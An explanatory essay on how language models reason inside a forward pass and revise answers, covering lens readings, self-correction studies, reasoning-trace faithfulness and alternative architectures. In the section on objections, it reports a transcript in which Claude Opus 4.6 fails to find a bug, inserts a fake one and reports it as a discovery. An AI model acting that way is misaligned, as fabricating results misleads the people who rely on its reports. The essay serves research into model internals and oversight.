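Nanda says that the most advanced models can do two or three dependent steps of arithmetic in one forward pass. The timing in the lens suggests why they can't do more. In the sum above, 21 reached the top at layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later. From about layer 92 the network is mostly preparing the next token, so at that pace only one more intermediate result would fit. This is a crude estimate from one sum and one model, and a model might make better use of its earlier layers on a harder problem.

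A model can also need fewer steps at the end by doing some of the work as it processes the prompt. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", before the prompt mentions sport. To answer, it then only needs to fetch the right fact. This looks like what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, and it means that a two-step question doesn't always need both steps in the final pass.

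A model can even work on a problem silently while writing about something else. The Anthropic researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting, but partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the later layers and then "seven".

A second task competed somewhat with the calculation. When the model also had to concentrate on a subject such as citrus fruits, the result of the calculation appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The fruit and the result almost never appeared at the same token, whereas two subjects that needed no calculation, such as fruit and farm animals, shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

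### Keeping a number or a hangman word in mind

Suppose a chatbot is choosing the word in a game of hangman and says, "I've thought of a word." It has written nothing that identifies the word, so when it responds to the first guess, it can use only the conversation and the stored states from earlier tokens. One of those states may contain a particular word. If not, the model can still give answers that are consistent with one another and find a word that fits them at the end. A game that ends with a valid word is therefore weak evidence that the model chose one at the start.

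Copying the conversation allows a better test. Suppose a model has agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10, and ten copies of the conversation each continue with a different question, from "Is it 1?" to "Is it 10?" A model that had one number in mind and answered honestly would say yes in exactly one copy. Several yeses, or none, would suggest that it had no single number in mind. A single yes would support the idea that it had one but wouldn't prove it, because a model with a strong preference for 7 could choose 7 anew in each copy.

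Researchers can use the lens to look for the chosen item directly. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped it for "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. The paper argues that what the lens shows therefore affects the answer, unlike a scoreboard, which can be edited without changing the result of the game.

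This shows where the answer came from, but not when the model chose it. The researchers took the reading when the model was about to name the sport, and they applied the swap at every position, so the model may have picked soccer only at that point.

A smaller test comes closer to hangman. In seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of something and not reveal it yet. In the chat-trained model, but usually not in the base model, the item later named was already at or near the top of the lens while the model was still reading the request. But a favourite answer could appear at both points without the model having kept it in between. It would help to remove the item from the earlier states and see whether the model then named something else.

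Another experiment shows that a model can carry a concept from one position to another without writing it. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the question. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it named the thought. The researchers then disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers best suited to moving such information between positions. Correct reports of planted concepts fell from 54% to 9%, but did not fall when random heads were disabled.

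In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a preliminary test of memory over longer gaps. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with unrelated words in between. Removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word over longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. The task is still easier than hangman because "violin" stays in the text, where the model can look it up.

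The J-space holds surprisingly little. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens at any time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. Attention can still reach the stored states where the model first read those words, so it may not have forgotten them. If the model silently chose a hangman word, that word could survive in the same way. Claude evidently has the means to keep an unspoken item, but showing that it normally keeps one through a whole game would take a test like the ten copies, combined with interventions on the stored states.

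### Steps, settling and revision

In the sum, the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. It needs the earlier numbers to reach the later ones, so this is not a revision, and neither is the change from "accountant" to "an". A revision would replace one answer with another answer to the same question. Researchers could confirm a revision by blocking the replacement and checking that the model gives the first answer.

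Some changes in the lens readings only look like changes of mind. In Sonnet 4.5's version of the sum, near misses such as 26 and 29 appear along with 21. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its method can pick out a near miss while a concept is still forming and the right one a few layers later. A reading of 26 followed by 21 may therefore show the model's representation of the number becoming more exact, rather than the model correcting a wrong answer.

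Different tools can also give different readings of the same forward pass. On one two-hop question, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", so the model seems to reach its answer in stages. The *tuned lens*, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, so the model seems to have the answer for most of the pass. The Anthropic researchers argue that the tuned lens predicts the output from early clues and skips the intermediate steps. Whichever tool is right, a list of words from successive layers is not enough to show that a model changed its mind.

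Claude settles on one of two competing readings within a pass. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other. Even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible, the state in each case tended to end up nearer one country.

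This is choosing rather than revising, because the early layers contained a mixture and there was no first choice to overturn. The researchers report how the cases were distributed at different layers, which doesn't show whether any case switched sides after settling.

An experiment on avoiding a word comes closer. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when it was supposed to avoid France.

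The model therefore seems to use an early representation of France to avoid saying "France". Suppressing a candidate word before output would be an important part of revision, but this case isn't a change of mind, because the instruction ruled France out from the beginning. The model may have represented France as the country to avoid and never as its answer.

Removing the J-space while the model processes ordinary text gives another hint. In some passages, the intact model made a specific prediction based on something it had inferred, such as a botanist's nationality or a medical paper's subject. Without the J-space, it predicted something plausible but generic. The network may have a default continuation ready that the inference overrides, or the default may form only when the inference is missing. To distinguish these, researchers would need to check whether the generic word is the top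 prediction at an earlier layer of the intact model.

#### Objections that change nothing

Claude can also represent an objection without acting on it. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it liked less. Right after this, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases, and it never switched to arguing for the one it preferred. When they started its answer with a factual error instead, it almost always corrected itself or stopped.

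In a similar test, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden subject showed up in the lens in nearly every trial. Words related to failure also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. The researchers haven't shown that these words come from the failure and not simply from the instruction, so the result doesn't establish that the model noticed its lapse.

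A change of course sometimes shows up before the words that reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. At the comma where it changed direction, the lens showed "panic". At the word "add" it showed "fake", before the model had written anything about deception. These signals came earlier, relative to the revealing words, than the jump at "Wait" in Merzouk and colleagues' length predictions. But this is a single transcript that the researchers selected, and the model changed its plan over a stretch of text rather than replacing an answer within one pass.

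Some early commitments also go uncorrected. Jacopin reports that in the small models he tested, no later layer undid an early choice. An Opus 4.6 transcript shows something similar on a larger scale. The model repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, but kept writing 48, wrote that this was a mistake, and finally answered 48. Even over many forward passes, its reasoning did not overcome whatever pushed it towards 48.

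Together, these experiments make it plausible that one representation can override another before the model outputs a token, but I don't think any of them clearly shows revision.

### No way back to an earlier layer

The lens may also be unsuited to detecting a change of mind, because it produces a list of words with no indication of how they relate. If the list includes both "bookkeeper" and "accountant", a reader can't tell which is the answer, which the model has rejected, or whether it has compared them at all. A plan to insert a clue that incriminates the gardener would be even harder to recognise.

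Each direction also stands for a single token, so a longer word such as "photosynthesis" appears only as a fragment. The researchers have tried an extension that covers whole words. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The extension has its own faults, including that it tends to jump to the final answer too early.

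Because the matrix averages the effects of a small change across a thousand unrelated texts, it may also miss what a model does when it reconsiders an answer in one particular text. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows little that makes sense. Either the model has nothing there that it could put into words, or the approximation breaks down so far from the output. The lens would therefore not show a candidate answer that the model considered and dropped in those layers.

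The architecture sets a firmer limit. Dehaene and Naccache point out that brain circuits feed back into themselves, which can keep a thought going, while a transformer runs through its layers once. But they add that successive layers can do some of the work of repeated processing, as the arithmetic shows, and that writing tokens creates a kind of loop.

In principle, a model can revise its work within a forward pass, because a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one produced. But the later layer can't send the problem back to be worked out again. If the model misinterprets the question at layer 40 and detects the error only at layer 80, it has only the remaining layers to correct it before producing a token.

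## Revision on the page: drafts, retractions and reasoning traces

A model can write down a faulty draft and run it through the whole network again, even though it can't send a problem back to an earlier layer. To fix the draft, it still has to detect that something is wrong.

### Getting the word count right with a draft

Suppose a user asks for one sentence about a lighthouse and wants the answer to open with its own total word count. In a reasoning trace, the model can write the sentence first and the number afterwards:

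1. It drafts the sentence: "The lamp turns all night above the rocks."
2. It numbers the words, from "1 The" to "8 rocks".
3. It puts the total in front: "Eight words: The lamp turns all night above the rocks."
4. It counts this new version and gets ten, because the opening added two words.
5. It corrects the number: "Ten words: The lamp turns all night above the rocks." "Ten" is a single word, just as "Eight" was, so the total stays at ten.
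6. It ends the trace and copies the last version into the answer.

None of these steps takes much foresight. The trace has the sentence first and then the number, and the model copies them into the answer in the opposite order. The wrong "Eight" is still in the trace, but the user never sees it.

However, if the answer includes the draft, the number will be wrong for the response as a whole, as it was for one model in the Artificial Analysis test.

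This could most easily go wrong at the fourth step. A model gains nothing from a draft if it doesn't recount, or if it recounts and still accepts "Eight". Researchers have argued for several years about how well models find mistakes in their own text.

### Does a second look help?

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a model criticise its own draft, rewrite it using the criticism, and repeat. They reported gains on tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematical reasoning. But later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so could make their results worse. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models also became less accurate when someone merely challenged their answers.

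The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of task. A rewrite can nearly always improve a dialogue reply, but any change to a correct maths answer makes it wrong.

Studies also differ in who decides when to revise. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, note that some of the reported gains depended on *oracle labels*, meaning the procedure had access to the correct answers. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right. If it reconsiders all of them, fixing 8 wrong answers and spoiling 10 right ones, its score falls to 68. If researchers use an answer key and ask it to reconsider only the 30 wrong answers, it fixes the same 8 and scores 78. The higher score hides the fact that the model is just as bad at judging its own work.

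Huang and colleagues also argued that researchers should compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computing power. One is *self-consistency*, in which the model answers a question several times and software picks the most common answer.

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models with no answer key or other outside help. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and gave a final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the review:

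| Model | Logic puzzles | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro in the last column) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

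The logic puzzles are the kind Lin and colleagues used in their proof, so a model can easily check a solution once it has written one down. Reviewing the answers corrected many wrong ones and made right ones wrong in at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. On both, the review fixed some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of the BBEH answers and spoiled 13.25%. On Humanity's Last Exam it fixed 11% and spoiled 8.5%, but only 11% of its answers had been right before the review. It therefore abandoned about three quarters of its right answers, which makes much of this look more like guessing twice than finding mistakes.

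A model can also routinely replace whatever it reviews. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

These results suggest that a second pass helps most when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. This roughly fits Vasileva's finding that, with many constraints, a second pass helped two of three models. Stav and colleagues leave self-consistency (taking the most common of several fresh answers) to future work, so we can't tell whether reviewing an answer works better.

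### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same mistake in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. When the model had to continue a reply that already contained "The answer is 3", it ended its turn without correcting the mistake. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model explained that the answer was 2.

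He calls the gap between the two versions the *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without reasoning modes was close to that, at 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

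A lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, since the error is the same in both versions. Tsui traces the gap to the training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", which often introduce a correction. In five common collections of example answers for training chatbots, at least half of the examples contained none of these words. In two collections of reasoning traces, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write model answers for a chatbot presumably delete their mistakes before submitting them, so the training data contains few examples of anyone making an error and then fixing it.

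Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. This probably works because a model usually ends its turn after giving an answer, while "Wait" makes it continue, and in human text a correction often follows "Wait".

Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two small models that distinguished their own errors from the user's. Shifting the state at the end of the error towards the "user" side made the models correct themselves more often, whereas random shifts usually didn't. But "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

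There are two reasons to be careful with the headline figure. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" can only help, and the scores don't show how many right answers it would spoil in ordinary use. Most of the errors also weren't the models' own. When Tsui took uncorrected errors from models' own output and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models may therefore leave many everyday mistakes uncorrected because they can't recognise them, whoever made them.

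### What training for correction achieves

Researchers have also trained models to correct themselves. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts, rewarding the model for improving its answer on the second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, released in 2025, with rewards for correct final answers, and the model's reasoning traces came to include passages such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate".

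Reasoning models like R1 had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. He also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which cut its blind spot by 76%. Nearly all the traces were about subjects other than maths, while the test questions were mostly mathematical, so the model evidently learned a general habit of correcting errors.

A model may have this habit but seldom benefit from it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 answers to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to mark every possible answer in a trace, and compared each one with the next. More than 90% of the time, the model confirmed the answer it already had. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer accounted for 17% to 48% of the tokens, but raised accuracy by only 1.4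 to 3.5 percentage points.

This method misses any correction that a model makes before it first reaches an answer. If the model fixes a wrong sign in the third line, its first answer is already right. The results therefore provide evidence about rechecking a finished solution, but little about corrections made along the way.

Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Training on the longest versions instead of the shortest raised final accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from getting the first answer right more often. Rechecking contributed 0.3 points. Traces full of rechecking are therefore useful training material, apparently because they show more ways of solving a problem.

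d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a trace. They examined more than a million traces, mostly from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained with reinforcement learning. Only about 6% of the traces contained such a change, and these were much less likely to end in a right answer. For the small Qwen model, the figures were 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without.

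That comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes sliding-block puzzles, where the model changed strategy most often and almost never found a solution. On maths problems alone, the model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it didn't. Comparing answers to the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. Even this gap doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, since the model may change strategy because its first approach has already failed.

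When the researchers told the same model to reconsider every maths answer, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It fixed about two answers for each one it spoiled. So a model that rarely makes useful changes by itself can still benefit from being told to look again.

### The seahorse emoji

Readers don't usually see the corrections in a model's reasoning trace, but they do see those in an ordinary answer. In September 2025, people found that asking ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji produced a string of corrections. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* traces the craze to a post on X on September 6. In one conversation, GPT-5 offered a dragon, noted that it was a dragon, and then offered merpeople, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish. It withdrew most of them, saying each time that the next would be the real one.

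There is no seahorse emoji, but models produce text as if there were one. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Theia Vogel. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and the training text may include their mistake, or the models may generalise from the many other sea creatures that do have emoji.

This explains the false belief but not the series of animal emojis. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, another blog post, passes on an explanation by Brian Huang. To write a word, a model has to produce a final hidden state that resembles the output vector for that word's token. For the seahorse emoji, it produces something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The output layer then compares this state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, but none of those vectors is for a seahorse emoji.

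A toy version with three numbers shows what happens next. Let the state be 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji", and score each token by adding up the numbers for the properties it has:

| Output | Properties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | sea, horse, emoji | 4 |
| Horse emoji | horse, emoji | 3 |
| Fish emoji | sea, emoji | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | sea, horse | 2 |

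The horse and the fish score highest because the best match is missing. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and an emoji can take several tokens, but the principle would be the same.

Once the model has output a fish emoji, it recognizes it as a fish on the next forward pass. The fish doesn't match the request, so the model retracts it. The next attempt fails for the same reason, because the vocabulary still has no seahorse emoji and the text still implies that one exists.

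Futurism took the seahorse emoji episode as a reminder that chatbots still make huge factual errors. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that it is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model represents what it is supposed to write but has no way to write it. Both seem partly right, since the factual error leads the model to try to write the emoji, and the gap in its vocabulary leads it to produce a horse instead.

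If Huang's explanation is correct, the model had a fairly specific target before it wrote anything, but detected its error only by reading the token it had produced. The episode therefore shows no sign of revision before a token appears. A model with a reasoning trace could make the same failed attempts in the trace and then tell the user that the emoji doesn't exist.

### Whether the trace decides the answer

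A model may work out its answer in the reasoning trace, or it may settle on the answer first and then write an explanation for it. Researchers can test this by cutting the trace off at different points and making the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, the trace has not changed it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence, and also before the first one. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. How often the answer stayed the same from beginning to end depended heavily on the task:

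| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87% to 99% |
| Writing a search query | 54% to 88% |
| Multiple choice | 50% to 68% |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 8% to 31% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, but this average mostly reflects the mix of tasks. It would have been far higher with more questions on maths and fewer on choosing tools.

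Whether a model works out its answer while writing the trace depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the type of task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answers with probes that predict the final answer from hidden states along the trace. They also had another language model read the trace and report when it revealed an answer. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test factual recall, DeepSeek-R1's answer was available long before the text revealed it. The researchers call such reasoning *performative*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the hidden states and the text at nearly the same pace, so the model seems to have worked it out as it wrote.

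There were exceptions even on MMLU. One question asked what a line of code outputs in Python 3. The probe predicted, with 90% confidence, an answer that would have been right for Python 2, until the model wrote at step 38 of the trace that the two versions differ. The answer in the text and the probe's prediction then both changed to another answer. This is one of the clearest examples of a change of mind, and it took place over many written tokens.

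For school maths, models mostly work out the answer in the reasoning trace. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small Qwen models could seldom give the right answer after one step, and their accuracy rose gradually with each further step. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the same kind of contrast within a set of yes-or-no tasks. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the reasoning began, using five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly when the question was whether a statement contained an anachronism or whether some behavior was socially acceptable (an AUC of about 0.99 or more), but less well for logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88).

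Logical deduction was also the task on which reasoning helped most. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65% to 90%, but left its accuracy on anachronisms at about 87%. We would expect this from the limit on layers, because a model that can answer within a single forward pass does not need the trace.

However, written reasoning can change an answer that the model had available from the start. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, the models usually gave the same answer, but when they replaced it with misleading reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

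#### Choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a search engine, or reply without one. Probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering the hidden states towards the opposite choice, at the strongest setting, reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the model had originally chosen to call the tool. Steering in an unrelated direction did not reverse any decisions.

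The traces often adapted to the new decision. In one example, a user asked to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs, but with steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues saw similar inventions, including a claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

This is good evidence that a trace can rationalise a decision that comes from somewhere else. It is weaker evidence that the early hidden state normally fixes the decision, because both groups kept steering while the model wrote, which would also affect a decision made halfway through. Changing only the state before the first word would be a better test.

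Some decisions about whether to act also form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the trace, probes predicted the decision no better than the text alone did (an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68), but at the end the AUC rose to 0.976. The tool-calling benchmarks may contain many easy cases, which a model can decide quickly from the list of tools.

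#### The point at which the answer settles

When the trace does affect the answer, some sentences matter more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked only at traces that had improved the answer. They made the model answer after each sentence and measured its confidence in that answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, confidence typically made one large jump, more than four times the size of the next largest. Before the jump, the model sometimes went through other answers with fairly high confidence. Afterwards it rarely changed its answer, even though the rest of the trace still contained doubts and checks.

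This jump came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. To test its importance, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer unchanged in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it.

The comparison is a little uneven, because when the changes came later, the model still had the undamaged first part to use. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed. Scalena and colleagues say the later text has little to no influence. That is true of the text as the model wrote it, but altering that text can evidently still change the answer.

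A model's expressions of doubt are sometimes genuine. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and similar moments were about half as frequent, per step, in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in other traces. But these moments didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's reading. The jump at "Wait" in the length predictions of Merzouk and colleagues doesn't show whether the expressed doubt or the internal change comes first, either.

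Probes can also mislead by detecting the next few words rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its hidden states just before it mentioned a wrong one. In 97% of cases, a probe could identify the candidate the model was about to name. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same states, was right 22% of the time, barely above chance. The final answer also became easy to read just before the model wrote its conclusion, so a probe's success at that point may not be evidence of a decision.

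The same researchers found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This agrees with the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on the same benchmark, a finding that forced answers also support. Claims that rest on a probe alone deserve more suspicion, particularly if the probe reads a state close to where the answer appears.

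### Revising a whole file

Agents that work on files can delete and replace text they have already written, which a trace doesn't allow. An agent might save a report, open it, and give a command to replace the third paragraph. The model writes this command from left to right like any other text, but the software that runs it deletes the old paragraph from the file. The agent can repeat this until it finds no more changes to make, and only then deliver the document.

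A model can also get outside help with checking. For the sentence about the lighthouse, it could save a draft, run a program that counts the words, and correct the number in the file. A programming agent can run its code and read the error messages. Huang and colleagues recommended this kind of external feedback in 2023, when models did poorly without it.

An agent may revise little even when it has the opportunity. The median coding run that Silva and colleagues recorded, for example, contained only two edits.

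## Models built to look ahead or to rewrite

Most language models write in a fixed order and learn by predicting one token at a time, so their failures alone can't show which of the two causes them. Some researchers have built models that change one or both. If the fixed order causes a failure, a model that can write in any order should do better on the same task.

### Training on several tokens at once

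In *multi-token prediction*, the model usually still writes one token at a time, but it trains on several. From the hidden state at each position, it has to predict the next token and, through small extra networks, one or more tokens after that. Training then minimises the sum of the errors:

loss = loss(next token) + loss(token after next) + …

In ordinary training, the model predicts "accountant" only after receiving "an". Here it must also predict "accountant" earlier, at "is", so storing information about the noun in the hidden state there directly reduces the loss.

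Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on finding routes. They made random maps with 100 nodes and one-way connections, and trained small transformers on example routes. The models then had to write routes between new pairs of nodes. For the harder pairs, a model had to join two or more known connections to a route it had already seen. The table shows the percentage of valid routes:

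| Training | Two connections to join | More than two | All test routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 64.3 | 33.3 | 89.3 |
| Two tokens, Meta's design | 66.8 | 35.6 | 88.7 |
| Three tokens, Meta's design | 62.2 | 37.2 | 86.9 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek's design | 68.5 | 34.4 | 90.9 |
| Two tokens, the researchers' six-layer design | 73.0 | 45.7 | 92.1 |

The gains are uneven, and Meta's designs made the models slightly worse overall. On maps with 300 nodes, basic two-token training reduced accuracy on the two-connection pairs from 56% to 50%, though it helped a little when the models had larger hidden states. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, the six-layer design raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.7% with the most training data.

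Suppose one training route runs A, C, E and another runs B, D, E. At A, a two-token model has to predict both C and E. Since D also leads to E, training raises the score of D too. This can help the model by teaching it that D is a useful stop on the way to E, even for routes it has never seen. But the model may also produce a route that goes straight from A to D, where there is no road.

The follow-up paper *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect. On random maps, the probability that models gave to legal moves fell from 99.5% with one-token training to 98.5% with four-token training. If these rates held for every move, a ten-move route would stay legal 95% of the time with one-token training and 86% with four-token training.

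They also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan and sometimes forced them to make a legal but unplanned turn. The one-token model still reached its destination 69% of the time, and the four-token model 71%. An eight-token model reached it 73% of the time when it was also trained to bring its predicted hidden states closer to the ones it would have at those later positions. Training on later tokens therefore did little to help the models recover from a forced turn.

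These models learn one map during training, whereas the path-star task supplies a new graph in every prompt. A model may therefore find better routes because it has learned the map better, not because it searches further ahead. The researchers' best design also gives the extra network the correct next node during training, which restores some of the help that teacher forcing provides.

### Thinking without words

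A model can also do more work before each token. The simplest method is to insert dummy *pause tokens*, which give the network extra positions to compute in before it answers. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, trained a one-billion-parameter model this way. Its score rose by 18 points on a reading comprehension test but by only one point on school maths.

The limit on layers may help explain the difference. Every pause token enters the network as the same vector, so pauses allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

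*Continuous thought* removes that limit. In Coconut (Hao et al., 2024), the model's final hidden state replaces a written token as its next input, so the result of one pass can go through all the layers again. Other models repeat the same layers several times before writing a token, which *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes as a way to deepen reasoning. If such a model misreads a question in its middle layers, it could in principle correct the mistake in the next round, before writing anything.

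Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, tested continuous thought on a graph puzzle. The model receives the shuffled connections of two identically shaped trees, a starting node and two candidates, and has to say which candidate the start leads to. The candidates occupy matching places in the two trees, so the model has to trace the connections. The researchers trained tiny two-layer models from scratch:

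| Method | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 48.3% |
| Answer immediately, training on gradually harder questions | 49.0% |
| Continuous thoughts, training on full difficulty from the start | 47.8% |
| Write out the shortest path first | 63.5% |
| Coconut, with training targets for each thought | 97.6% to 99.9% |
| The researchers' method, with targets only for the answer | 99.9% |

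The method starts with short questions and adds one thought each time the questions get a step longer. The model evidently uses these thoughts, because its accuracy collapsed when the researchers replaced up to eight earlier thoughts with noise and let this affect the last one. If they restored the last thought, the model still answered correctly about 99% of the time.

The 63.5% is not good evidence that vectors are better than words for this task. A written path begins at the starting node, so the model has to choose the right branch before it has searched, as in path-star. The model was also trained without a gradual curriculum. A model that wrote out its search, or traced the path backwards from each candidate, might do much better.

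Some evidence comes from larger models. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) trained existing models of about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to reason in continuous vectors, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. But a higher score doesn't prove that the models reasoned in the vectors. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* cites audits that found high accuracy without any such reasoning.

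### How a diffusion model fills in blanks

Continuous thought gives a model more time before each token, but the answer still comes out from left to right. A *diffusion language model* doesn't have to write in that order. The most common kind, masked diffusion, works like this:

1. Software puts a row of blanks, called *masks*, after the prompt.
2. In one forward pass, the model predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides.
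3. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and leaves the other positions blank.
4. The model runs again on the partly filled text, and this continues until no blanks remain.

Researchers train the model by hiding random tokens in ordinary text and having it predict them. The model therefore practices filling in the middle of a sentence from the words on both sides, as well as continuing from the beginning. In the lighthouse example, it could write "The lamp turns all night above the rocks" first and fill in the opening word count last, without a separate draft.

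Filling several blanks in the same round is faster, but the tokens may not fit together because the model chooses each one independently of the others. Suppose it gives "accountant" a probability of 0.4, and "bookkeeper" and "clerk" 0.3 each. The most likely article is then "a", at 0.6, while the most likely noun is "accountant". Filling both blanks at once produces "a accountant". If the model fills in "a" first, it can choose "bookkeeper" or "clerk" in the next round.

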